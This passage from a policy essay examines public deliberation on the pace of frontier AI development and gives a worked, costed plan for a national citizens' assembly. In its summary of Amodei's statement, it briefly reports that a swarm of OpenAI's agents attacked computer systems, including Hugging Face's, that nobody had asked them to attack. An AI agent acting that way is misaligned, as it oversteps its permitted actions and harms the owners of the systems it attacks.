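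The organisers arranged an evaluation by FIDE North America, an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies. FIDE also advised on the design, so it is partly assessing its own advice.

### The Citizens' Track and the Global Citizens' Assembly

The Citizens' Track on AI is a coalition that wants to build public deliberation into international decisions on AI. Connected by Data, a British campaign group, is its interim secretariat. The coalition's supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute, the ISWE Foundation, the Digital Empowerment Foundation in India and Ugandan Women in AI. It wants both community assemblies on local decisions about AI and a global deliberation that feeds into talks between governments.

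The coalition is targeting the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for governments and others that first met in Geneva in July 2026 and can't make binding rules. The coalition published a white paper around the time of the meeting, and on 31 July it published recommendations for the next dialogue, asking the UN to support and facilitate a citizens' track. A recognised place in the programme would give citizens' recommendations an official audience, but not an official reply unless the UN promised one.

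In September the coalition held workshops on a toolkit for community assemblies. It scheduled one at Arizona State University's building in Washington. A toolkit is cheap and lets many places start at once. But results are hard to combine when local groups use different questions, so the coalition will need a few common questions if it wants to take the results to the UN.

The Global Citizens' Assembly, one of the coalition's supporters, is the nearest thing to a permanent global panel. Its forerunner brought together 100 people, chosen by lottery from around the world, to discuss climate change before the 2021 UN summit in Glasgow. Governments at the summit had no duty to respond to the assembly either. It is useful mainly because it showed that organisers can run a worldwide lottery and translate discussions between participants. Democracy Without Borders reported plans to launch a permanent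 assembly at a UN summit in New York in September 2024.

### Which exercises reached frontier development

*Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) sets out the Democracy Levels framework, which is meant to help outsiders evaluate how democratic a decision about AI is. The subject of the decision matters as much as the process, so the table gives both for each completed exercise.

| Exercise | Participants | Subject | Reply |
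|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI grants, 2023–24 | Ten teams, each with its own | Rules for AI products | None owed |
| OpenAI survey, 2025 | About 1,000 | An AI product's behaviour | Lists of changes accepted and declined |
| Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, 2023 | About 1,000 | An AI product's behaviour | None owed; one principle adopted |
| Meta and Stanford, 2023–24 | More than 1,000 each | An AI product's behaviour | None owed |
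| Belgium, 2024 | 60 | The EU's general approach to AI | None owed by the EU |
| Snohomish County, 2026 | 29 | A county's use of AI | Promise to consider |

None of these deliberations dealt with frontier development, meaning decisions about which models to train, how fast, and what tests a model must pass first. The Belgian panel's subject was broad enough to include it, but Belgium has no company developing frontier models, and the panel was not considering a decision of that kind.

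The AI companies could act on the public's views about frontier development, but they asked about chatbots instead. The organisations willing to raise larger questions have no control over the companies. British organisers of nanotechnology dialogues faced the same problem, because the research council that got results also set the agenda.

Product behaviour is still a proper subject for public deliberation, and it may matter more to most users than the date of the next release. Snohomish also showed that strangers with strong views on AI can work together. One software engineer left giving more weight to social effects, and a participant who had hoped to stop the county using AI came to see its value for translation. But neither kind of exercise addressed the pace of development, which the companies themselves were by then asking for help with.

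### The companies' statements on pace

In July 2026 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement whose organisers eventually reported 1,171 signatures. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow down automated AI research. They expected competitive pressure to keep companies from slowing down unilaterally.

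Amodei went further on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing the growth of AI's abilities. AI was doing more of the work of building its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of a serious accident. He proposed three steps:

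1. Each company gives outside evaluators permanent access, like an employee's, to check its safety practices.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Outside evaluators would have the same access as its own risk-assessment teams and could publish without its editorial control (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). Altman made the same pledge within hours, and Elon Musk, who runs a rival company, wrote "Dario is right".

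The companies have carried out part of this. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as evaluators and sets out rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) reported that Anthropic's evaluators had started work, and proposed a law that would require evaluators and set speed limits on AI that improves itself. These evaluators resemble the social scientists whom the nanotechnology programmes placed in laboratories, but their job is to check safety, and nobody has asked them to raise the public's concerns.

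Amodei wrote that society must have a say in how the technology "is used" and that slower progress would leave more time for public deliberation. In this plan, companies and governments decide how much extra time the public gets to discuss uses of the technology.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected to letting the companies set the pace of AI development. He agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, and was prepared to grant that Amodei's concern was real, but noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A limit on every company's speed can benefit the one that is ahead, which is a good reason for someone other than the companies to choose it.

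President Donald Trump rejected a slowdown in AI, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins", but most Americans thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, compared five national polls from 2026 in which between 55 and 77 percent of adults held one of these views. The range is wide partly because the questions were worded differently. None of the polls described the possible downsides of a slowdown, which a deliberation could do.

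### A world assembly as a trusted witness

On 23 September 2026, Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs, published *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, which called for a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both the AI companies and national governments. They had argued for choosing people by lottery to govern AI since at least 2023, when they published *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* with Sorota. The new argument starts from the companies' inability to slow down even when their leaders agree.

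American AI companies are racing one another, and the United States is racing China. Because each company can justify its speed by pointing to China, the race with China protects the race between companies from regulation.

People often describe such races as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Landemore and Tang think they are closer to a stag hunt, a game named after a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but each can catch a hare alone. Everyone prefers a share of the stag, so a hunter goes after a hare only for fear that another hunter will.

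Some invented numbers show how this works for two companies. The table gives the value of each outcome to one of them.

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | 4 | 0 |
| Company races | 3 | 3 |

Let *p* be the company's estimate of the probability that its rival will slow down. Slowing down is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3, so the company slows down if

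4*p* > 3, or *p* > 0.75.

Only the company's belief about its rival has to change. The requirement becomes stricter as the number of companies grows. With five companies, each needs all four of the others to hold back. If they decide independently, a company must be about 93 percent confident in each of the others to be 75 percent confident in all four, since 0.93⁴ ≈ 0.75.

Landemore and Tang concluded that the companies and countries need assurance more than they need a world government to force them. Assurance requires a way to verify what each side is doing and a witness that all sides believe. The evaluators partly meet the first requirement. But the companies bring them in, and they judge each company against limits the company set itself, so a rival company has little reason to trust their verdict, and a rival government has even less. An assembly that no company or state controls would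 serve as the witness.

Members of an assembly couldn't inspect a training run and would depend on the evaluators for facts. Their useful role would be to decide what the evaluators measure and how much risk is too much. That would take the choice of limits away from the companies, which is also Karpf's concern.

The proposal differs sharply from the plan Landemore had published a month earlier, in August, when she thought there was too little time to start with an assembly. She wanted AI companies to use their chatbots to consult hundreds of millions of people within months, followed by online discussions between participants, then national assemblies and a global one convened by the UN. She admitted the first stage would be unrepresentative and hard to audit. She also cited an investigation by The Economist, which found that the values AI models express are often more extreme than those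 of the average respondent in international surveys, so a model that summarised the world's opinions might distort them.

The August plan is fast because it runs on the companies' products, but that also means it couldn't provide an independent account of the public's views. A company would be right to doubt results collected by a rival's chatbot. The September plan solves this problem but gives up most of the speed.

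### Objections to the proposal

The argument depends on the payoffs. If winning the race alone were worth 5 in the table instead of 3, a company would do better to race even if it were certain its rival would slow down. The game would then be a prisoner's dilemma, and no witness could help. Trump's remark about winning implies that he sees the race this way. Landemore and Tang answer that a temporary lead "might ruin everyone, the leader included", which is true if the danger is loss of control over AI, but less obviously true if it is a cyberattack or unemployment. Governments' beliefs about the danger therefore matter more than the design of the assembly.

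The American and Chinese governments would also have to trust the assembly. If organisers allocated 100 seats by population, about 17 would go to people from China, 18 to people from India and 4 to Americans. Members from authoritarian countries could face pressure at home over how they voted. An American official would have an easy excuse to ignore the result, and a Chinese official might suspect the assembly's funders. Secret ballots and funding from many countries could offer some protection, but a reputation for neutrality takes years to build, and Amodei's concern was about the next 6 to 12 months.

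*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in August, argues that assemblies are well suited to saying what a society values and how much risk it will accept, because this takes slow thought and no technical diagnosis. It considers them badly suited to emergencies, such as a swarm of agents attacking websites. This objection narrows the proposal but does not defeat it, because members could agree in advance on the kinds of incident that should trigger a halt and leave evaluators to determine when one had happened.

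Another post on the same forum, *World citizen assembly about AI announcement*, warns against deciding too early. If a world assembly on climate had met in the early 1970s and reached a mild conclusion, governments might have cited it for decades, long after scientists knew better. AI changes faster than climate science did, so a conclusion from 2027 could be out of date by 2028. Organisers could reduce this risk by giving every recommendation an expiry date and planning the second assembly before the first meets.

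Nobody would be obliged to respond to the assembly. Landemore has compared the likely force of a global text on AI with that of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court enforces and many signatories break, but which campaigners and governments still cite. That kind of influence grows over decades. For a decision on pace, the companies that asked for help in September are the obvious ones to approach first. Before any lottery, they could promise either to replace their own limits with the assembly's in the instructions they give evaluators or to publish their reasons for refusing. Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas had earlier gone further, proposing that a citizens' assembly join or replace OpenAI's board. A written promise about the evaluators would be much easier to obtain, and if Anthropic and OpenAI refused even that, it would be hard to see how the assembly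 could influence governments that had never asked for it.

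## A worked plan for a citizens' assembly on frontier AI

A national government could put a question about frontier development to its own citizens without waiting for a world assembly. The illustrative plan below is for an imagined country of about Britain's size, whose government is deciding what independent evidence a developer must show before it releases a model more capable than any on the market. Prices are in pounds because many of the published costs are British. Prices without a named source are assumptions that an organiser would replace with real quotations.

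California is already working on part of this question. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reported that the governor signed two bills in September. One sets criteria for designating independent organisations to verify AI systems, and the other will, from 2029, bar unregistered people from doing certain AI audits. These laws deal mainly with who may check a developer, while the assembly would decide what the checkers should have to establish before a release.

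### The commission and the promise to reply

The commissioning body should state the task in two sentences, one to set out the problem and one to ask for solutions. Kapidžić (2024), in *How to organise a deliberative process at the local level?*, a guide for the Council of Europe, recommends this form and warns against wording that hints at the desired answer. The commission could read:

> AI companies regularly release models that can do more than any earlier one, and the government is deciding whether to set conditions for these releases. What independent evidence, if any, should a developer have to show before it releases a model more capable than any on the market? The science minister will reply in writing to every recommendation within 60 days of the assembly's report, giving reasons for accepting it, accepting it in part or rejecting it. The government will not publish or agree a draft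 rule before then. If an emergency forces it to act sooner, the minister will explain why to the assembly within a week. These duties pass to the minister's successor.

The words "if any" allow the assembly to recommend no rule at all. The 60 days match the two months British ministers already have to respond to parliamentary committee reports such as the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). That report also found that many British regulators have some responsibility for AI but none coordinates them, which is a good reason to name one minister.

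A parliamentary committee should also sign the commission, because it can summon the minister if there is no reply. Six House of Commons committees commissioned Climate Assembly UK, which met in 2020 to discuss how the country should reach net zero emissions. The Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy Committee's *Findings of the Report of Climate Assembly UK* (2021) records a hearing whose witnesses included two assembly members and a minister.

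A weak commission is easy to recognise because it promises only to listen. When Belgium's AI panel finished in 2024, the prime minister told members that their message had been heard and would be taken into account, according to FPS Foreign Affairs, the ministry that ran the panel. Officials could also break a strong commission by settling the rule privately while the assembly is meeting. A leaked draft or a contract for a particular kind of test would reveal this.

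### Who runs it

The ministry would hire an outside operator to recruit members, plan the sessions and supply facilitators. An oversight group would settle disputes, and a content group would prepare the briefing and propose witnesses. DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies, describes this structure in its guide. The guide also describes good-practice principles from the OECD's *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions*, a study of nearly 300 cases. Under these principles, the operator makes the final decisions on process.

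The contract has to state plainly who is responsible for what. In the Scottish Government's *Scotland's Climate Assembly*, an organiser recalled that working out responsibilities had at times held up the assembly. One interviewee believed the secretariat was part of the government, though it was supposed to be at arm's length. If witnesses start sending their questions to the ministry instead of the operator, the same confusion has set in.

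### Members and quotas

The assembly would have 110 members. National assemblies usually have 100 to 185, by DemocracyNext's count, so 110 leaves room for a few to drop out. Climate Assembly UK selected 110 people, of whom 108 came to the first weekend and 103 to the last, according to its final report, *The path to net zero*. It kept a far larger share of its members than the 2008 nanotechnology forum did.

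The operator would set quotas for sex, age, region, ethnicity, education, vote at the last election and opinion of AI. Climate Assembly UK also used seven criteria, including concern about climate change. More than seven would make the draw hard to complete. The table gives the quotas for age, education and opinion of AI. The age and education shares are the British ones that Climate Assembly UK used. The opinion shares are invented, though the first falls within the range of the American polls of 2026.

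| Quota | Share of the public | Seats |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–29 | 22% | 24 |
| Aged 30–44 | 24% | 26 |
| Aged 45–59 | 25% | 28 |
| Aged 60 or over | 29% | 32 |
| Few or no qualifications | 36% | 40 |
| Middle-level qualifications | 37% | 40 |
| Higher qualifications | 27% | 30 |
| Thinks AI is moving too fast | 60% | 66 |
| Thinks the pace is about right | 20% | 22 |
| Thinks AI is moving too slowly | 10% | 11 |
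| Unsure | 10% | 11 |

Politicians, party employees, the ministry's staff and paid lobbyists could not serve. Everyone else could, including people who work for AI companies.

### How many letters to send

Climate Assembly UK sent 30,000 letters and received 1,748 acceptances, a rate of 5.8 percent, which is within the usual British range of 3 to 7 percent. Belgium's AI panel had a slightly higher rate of 6.6 percent, with 1,070 acceptances from 16,200 invitations.

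The simplest method is to divide the number of seats by a cautious response rate. A German assembly on democracy planned for 160 members and a 3 percent response:

160 ÷ 0.03 ≈ 5,333 letters.

Bürgerrat Demokratie's *How sortition works* explains that the organisers assumed a low acceptance rate so that they would have people to choose from. If only 3 percent had accepted, there would have been exactly one candidate for each seat and no way to meet the quotas.

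It is safer to work from the group that is hardest to recruit. Suppose that only 1 percent of people with few or no qualifications accept. The plan needs three groups of 110 people, one to deliberate and two for comparison (explained below), and each needs 40 people from this group, or 120 in all. With *N* letters,

*N* × 0.36 × 0.01 ≥ 120, so *N* ≥ 33,333.

Sending 40,000 letters would produce about 144 acceptances from this group, which leaves 24 in reserve. Total acceptances would be about 1,200 at a 3 percent response rate and 2,320 at 5.8 percent. As Climate Assembly UK did, the operator would send 80 percent of the letters to addresses chosen at random from the whole country and 20 percent to addresses in the poorest areas, where fewer people tend to reply.

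The minister and the committee chair would sign the letter. It would say how much members are paid, and that some people who accept will only be asked to fill in surveys. A week before the deadline, the operator should count the replies for each quota. If any group is short, sending more letters to areas where people in that group live will usually make up the shortfall. Personal invitations would be quicker, but they would undermine the lottery.

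### Weekends, pay and witnesses

Members would meet for four weekends of 13 hours each and four online evenings of two hours each, 60 hours in total. DemocracyNext recommends at least four full days, and Kapidžić gives five days as the benchmark for local assemblies. Many national assemblies last 15 to 25 days, so eight days and four evenings is short, but it is defensible because the question is narrow.

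Each member would earn £15 an hour, or £900 in total, paid after each session. That comes to £195 a weekend, compared with £150 at Climate Assembly UK. Boulder, Colorado, pays each member of its assembly $1,000, according to New America's *Dollars for Democracy*. The operator would also pay for travel, hotels, meals and care for children or other relatives.

Climate Assembly UK heard 47 speakers over six weekends (Carbon Brief's *Q&A*), or about eight a weekend. Thirty speakers would be enough for this assembly, and its members would choose eight of them.

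| Weekend | Subject | Witnesses | Members produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How companies build, test and release models, and what could go wrong | 10 | A list of dangers the evidence must cover |
| 2 | Who should gather the evidence, and how regulators handle medicines and aircraft | 10 | Conditions for calling an evaluator independent |
| 3 | How much evidence is enough, and what delay costs | 8, chosen by members | Draft recommendations |
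| 4 | Objections from a developer and a critic | 2 | Final votes and report |

Some of the witnesses could come from the dispute in California. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed the two bills because it feared a patchwork of rules, while OpenAI supported them and asked Congress for mandatory national requirements based on what a model can do. The governor had vetoed a broader bill in 2024 because it set strict standards by a model's size, without enough regard to whether anyone used the model in high-risk settings. Members would have to deal with the same objection. They would also have to decide how large a step in ability should trigger the rule, because otherwise a company with a tiny lead over its rivals would need a full set of tests every time.

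On the third weekend, members would read three files about an imaginary model. In the first, the company has run all the tests itself and found nothing wrong. In the second, outside evaluators had the model for six weeks and found two serious faults, and the company has fixed one. In the third, the evaluators ran out of time. Members would vote on whether to allow each release, then try to write a rule that fits their votes. This should expose disagreements that general talk about "sufficient evidence" would hide.

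The official who will draft the rule should attend every weekend and answer questions but have no vote. Each table of about seven members would have its own facilitator. The assembly would publish the votes on every proposal, including those that fail.

The most likely failure is that companies send public relations staff instead of engineers. Members will notice when nobody can tell them how long the last round of testing took.

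### The budget

Published costs vary a great deal, partly because some organisers count expenses that others leave out.

| Assembly | Members | Meetings | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate Assembly UK, 2020 | 108 | Three weekends in person, three online | £520,000 |
| Citizens' Assembly of Scotland | About 100 | Four in person, the rest online | £938,000 |
| Ireland, gender equality | 99 | | Over €1.5 million |
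| Ireland, drug use | | Six | €1.6 million |

The British figure comes from Climate Assembly UK's *Budget* and the Scottish one from the Scottish Government's *Citizens' Assembly of Scotland*, which gives an original budget of £1.37 million and says that the pandemic prevented some in-person meetings. The Irish figures come from Mc Donagh's *Citizens' assemblies cost taxpayers over €6.8 million, new figures reveal*.

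The plan would cost about £944,000.

| Item | Working | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Letters and selection | 40,000 × £1.20, plus £17,000 for the draws | £65,000 |
| Members' pay | 110 × 60 hours × £15 | £99,000 |
| Travel, hotels, meals and care | 110 × 4 weekends × £350 | £154,000 |
| Venue | 4 × £20,000 | £80,000 |
| Facilitators | 18 people for 8 days and 4 evenings | £65,000 |
| Project staff | About 11 months | £170,000 |
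| Briefing and witnesses | 30 × £500, plus £25,000 for the briefing | £40,000 |
| Website, recordings and press | | £50,000 |
| Follow-up group | One year | £40,000 |
| Evaluation | Surveys and an outside team | £95,000 |
| Contingency | 10 percent | £86,000 |
| Total | | £944,000 |

That is about £8,600 per member, compared with £4,800 for Climate Assembly UK, which met online for half its weekends and paid 2020 prices. Involve's *How much does a citizens' assembly cost?* puts the usual British range at £150,000 to £750,000. Without the evaluation, the follow-up group and the contingency, this plan would cost £723,000, near the top of that range.

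The government should pay the whole sum. Two charitable foundations paid more than three-quarters of the cost of Climate Assembly UK without having any say in its design, but the same arrangement for an assembly on AI would invite suspicion. If costs overrun, officials will be tempted to cut the evaluation and the follow-up group, because nobody will notice their absence until the assembly is over. Moving either to a "second phase" with no date would be a warning sign.

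### A calendar against the pace of releases

DemocracyNext allows at least two months to secure a commitment and design an assembly, and two more for the lottery. The calendar below keeps to that.

| Week | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The minister and the committee chair publish the commission |
| 1–8 | The ministry hires the operator; the content group writes the briefing |
| 9–17 | Letters, replies, lottery and first survey |
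| 18, 21, 24 and 27 | Assembly weekends, with online evenings between them |
| 29 | The assembly publishes its report |
| 38 | The minister's reply is due |
| 40 | The committee questions the minister and two members |
| 46 | The minister puts a rule to parliament |

This timetable is quick but plausible. The German parliament voted on 10 May 2023 to set up an assembly on food policy, and its 160 members first met 20 weeks later. They finished on 14 January 2024, after three weekends in person and six online evenings, according to the Bundestag.

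AI companies will keep releasing models during and after the assembly. At Google DeepMind's recent rate of four models in seven weeks, a company would release about five between the first and last weekends, and 26 before the rule reached parliament. One of these models might change what members thought they knew, so four precautions would help.

- The recommendations would refer to what a model can do and never to a named model.
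- Each weekend would start with a one-page note from the content group on what has changed since the last one. Members could reopen any earlier vote that the change affects.
- New evidence would close two weeks before the final weekend. Anything later would go to the follow-up group.
- Every recommendation would expire after 18 months unless the follow-up group renewed it.

The follow-up group would consist of 25 assembly members, chosen by a second lottery. It would meet for one day every three months for a year, and the oversight group could call it together within 14 days after a serious incident or an unexpected jump in AI ability. It could confirm a recommendation, mark it as out of date, or recall the whole assembly for an online weekend. It could not write new recommendations, since 25 people should not overrule the full assembly of 110. A government that liked the result could make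 the arrangement permanent. In *Can Citizen Participation Be Institutionalised?*, El Herfi, Kies and Paulis (2025) compared eight standing mechanisms in Europe for the Luxembourg parliament. They judged the permanent citizens' dialogue of Belgium's German-speaking Community the best integrated into law and politics, and suggested giving citizens' committees a role in following up recommendations.

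Members of a permanent panel may slowly turn into insiders who talk like the officials they meet, and the quieter ones may stop coming. Replacing half the group each year would limit this.

Companies may also rush to release models before the rule takes effect, which would show up as a cluster of releases around week 46. The minister can remove the incentive by announcing in week 0 that any rule will also apply to models already on sale, after a grace period of a few months.

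### Surveys, comparison groups and a public log

This plan would have two comparison groups, whereas the 2008 nanotechnology forum had none. The operator would choose 330 people from those who accept the invitation, so that together they match the quotas, then divide them at random into three groups of 110. One group would deliberate, another would receive only the briefing, and the third would receive nothing. All three would therefore consist of people willing to give up four weekends to discuss AI. A separate survey of 1,000 people who never received an invitation would show how much these volunteers differ from the public.

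Everyone would answer the same questions just before the first weekend, just after the last, and a year later. Some questions would use new invented evidence files, so that members could not just repeat what they had practised. With 110 people in each group, a gap of less than about 13 percentage points could be due to chance, so the evaluators should not make much of one that small. They should also publish the questions in advance and count the "don't knows" in every result.

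The main risk is that people in the comparison groups lose interest. Paying them £20 per survey would help, but the comparison becomes doubtful if fewer than about 70 percent answer the last one.

An outside team would watch the small groups and interview members to judge whether the sessions were fair, which surveys do not show. The research centre CRÉDOC did this for France's citizens' convention on the end of life and concluded that the debate had been respectful and productive. But the body that organised the convention had commissioned that evaluation, so here the parliamentary committee would choose the evaluators. Newcastle University's politics department led the evaluation of Climate Assembly UK, with colleagues in Dublin and Canada (*CAUK Evaluation*, 2021). The team should still be under contract after the ministers have left their posts. The second part of the German food assembly's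 evaluation, *Bürgerrat „Ernährung im Wandel“ Wissenschaftliche Evaluation* (Sack, Marx and colleagues, 2025), is dated 21 months after the assembly's last session.

The committee would also keep a public log of what became of each recommendation. It would update the log every three months for three years and give a copy to a national archive each time. These entries are invented.

| Recommendation | Vote | Minister's reply | Reason given | Current state |
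|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators get six weeks with the finished model | 92–14 | Accepted in part: four weeks | Longer would delay security fixes | In the draft rule |
| The developer may not choose its own evaluator | 81–25 | Accepted | | In the draft rule |
| Models with published weights need a second test | 70–36 | Rejected | No reliable test exists yet | Follow-up group reviews in six months |

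The log fails if it fills up with phrases such as "under consideration". Any entry that has such a status for two updates in a row should go back to the committee, which can ask the minister about it in public.

### A cheaper version

A government with less money could instead hold a citizens' jury, which has 12 to 30 members and lasts two to seven days, according to Involve's *How much does a citizens' jury cost?*. Suppose it has 24 members, who meet for five days over two weekends. About nine seats would go to people with few or no qualifications and, by the same reasoning as before, 5,000 letters should bring in 18 such people. The jury would cost roughly £150,000, a sixth of the cost of the full plan.

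| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Letters and selection | £12,000 |
| Pay, travel, hotels and care | £29,000 |
| Venue and facilitators | £18,000 |
| Project staff | £50,000 |
| Briefing and witnesses | £15,000 |
| Before-and-after survey and public log | £15,000 |
| Contingency | £14,000 |
| Total | £153,000 |

A 24-person jury is much more likely than a 110-member assembly to give an unrepresentative answer. Suppose 60 percent of the public would favour a strict rule after studying the subject. If members are drawn at random and vote independently, a majority would oppose the rule about 11 percent of the time in the jury and about 1 percent of the time in the assembly. Someone who thinks AI is moving too slowly would also have only one or two allies on the jury. The jury would have no comparison groups, so organisers could not show that deliberation had changed anything, and no follow-up group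 to revise its advice.

It would keep the written commission, the 60-day reply and the log, which cost almost nothing. A government that has to cut further should cut members or days first.

An open website can also be used to consult many people. California opened its Engaged California programme on AI to every resident in May 2026. By October it had a report, whose strongest themes were holding companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for safe use (*Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities*, 2026). One participant suggested testing models for bias before release. Such a consultation shows what concerns people, but participants select themselves, and they don't have to decide how many weeks of testing are enough. It would work well in weeks 1 to 8 of the full plan, when the content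 group is deciding what the briefing should cover.
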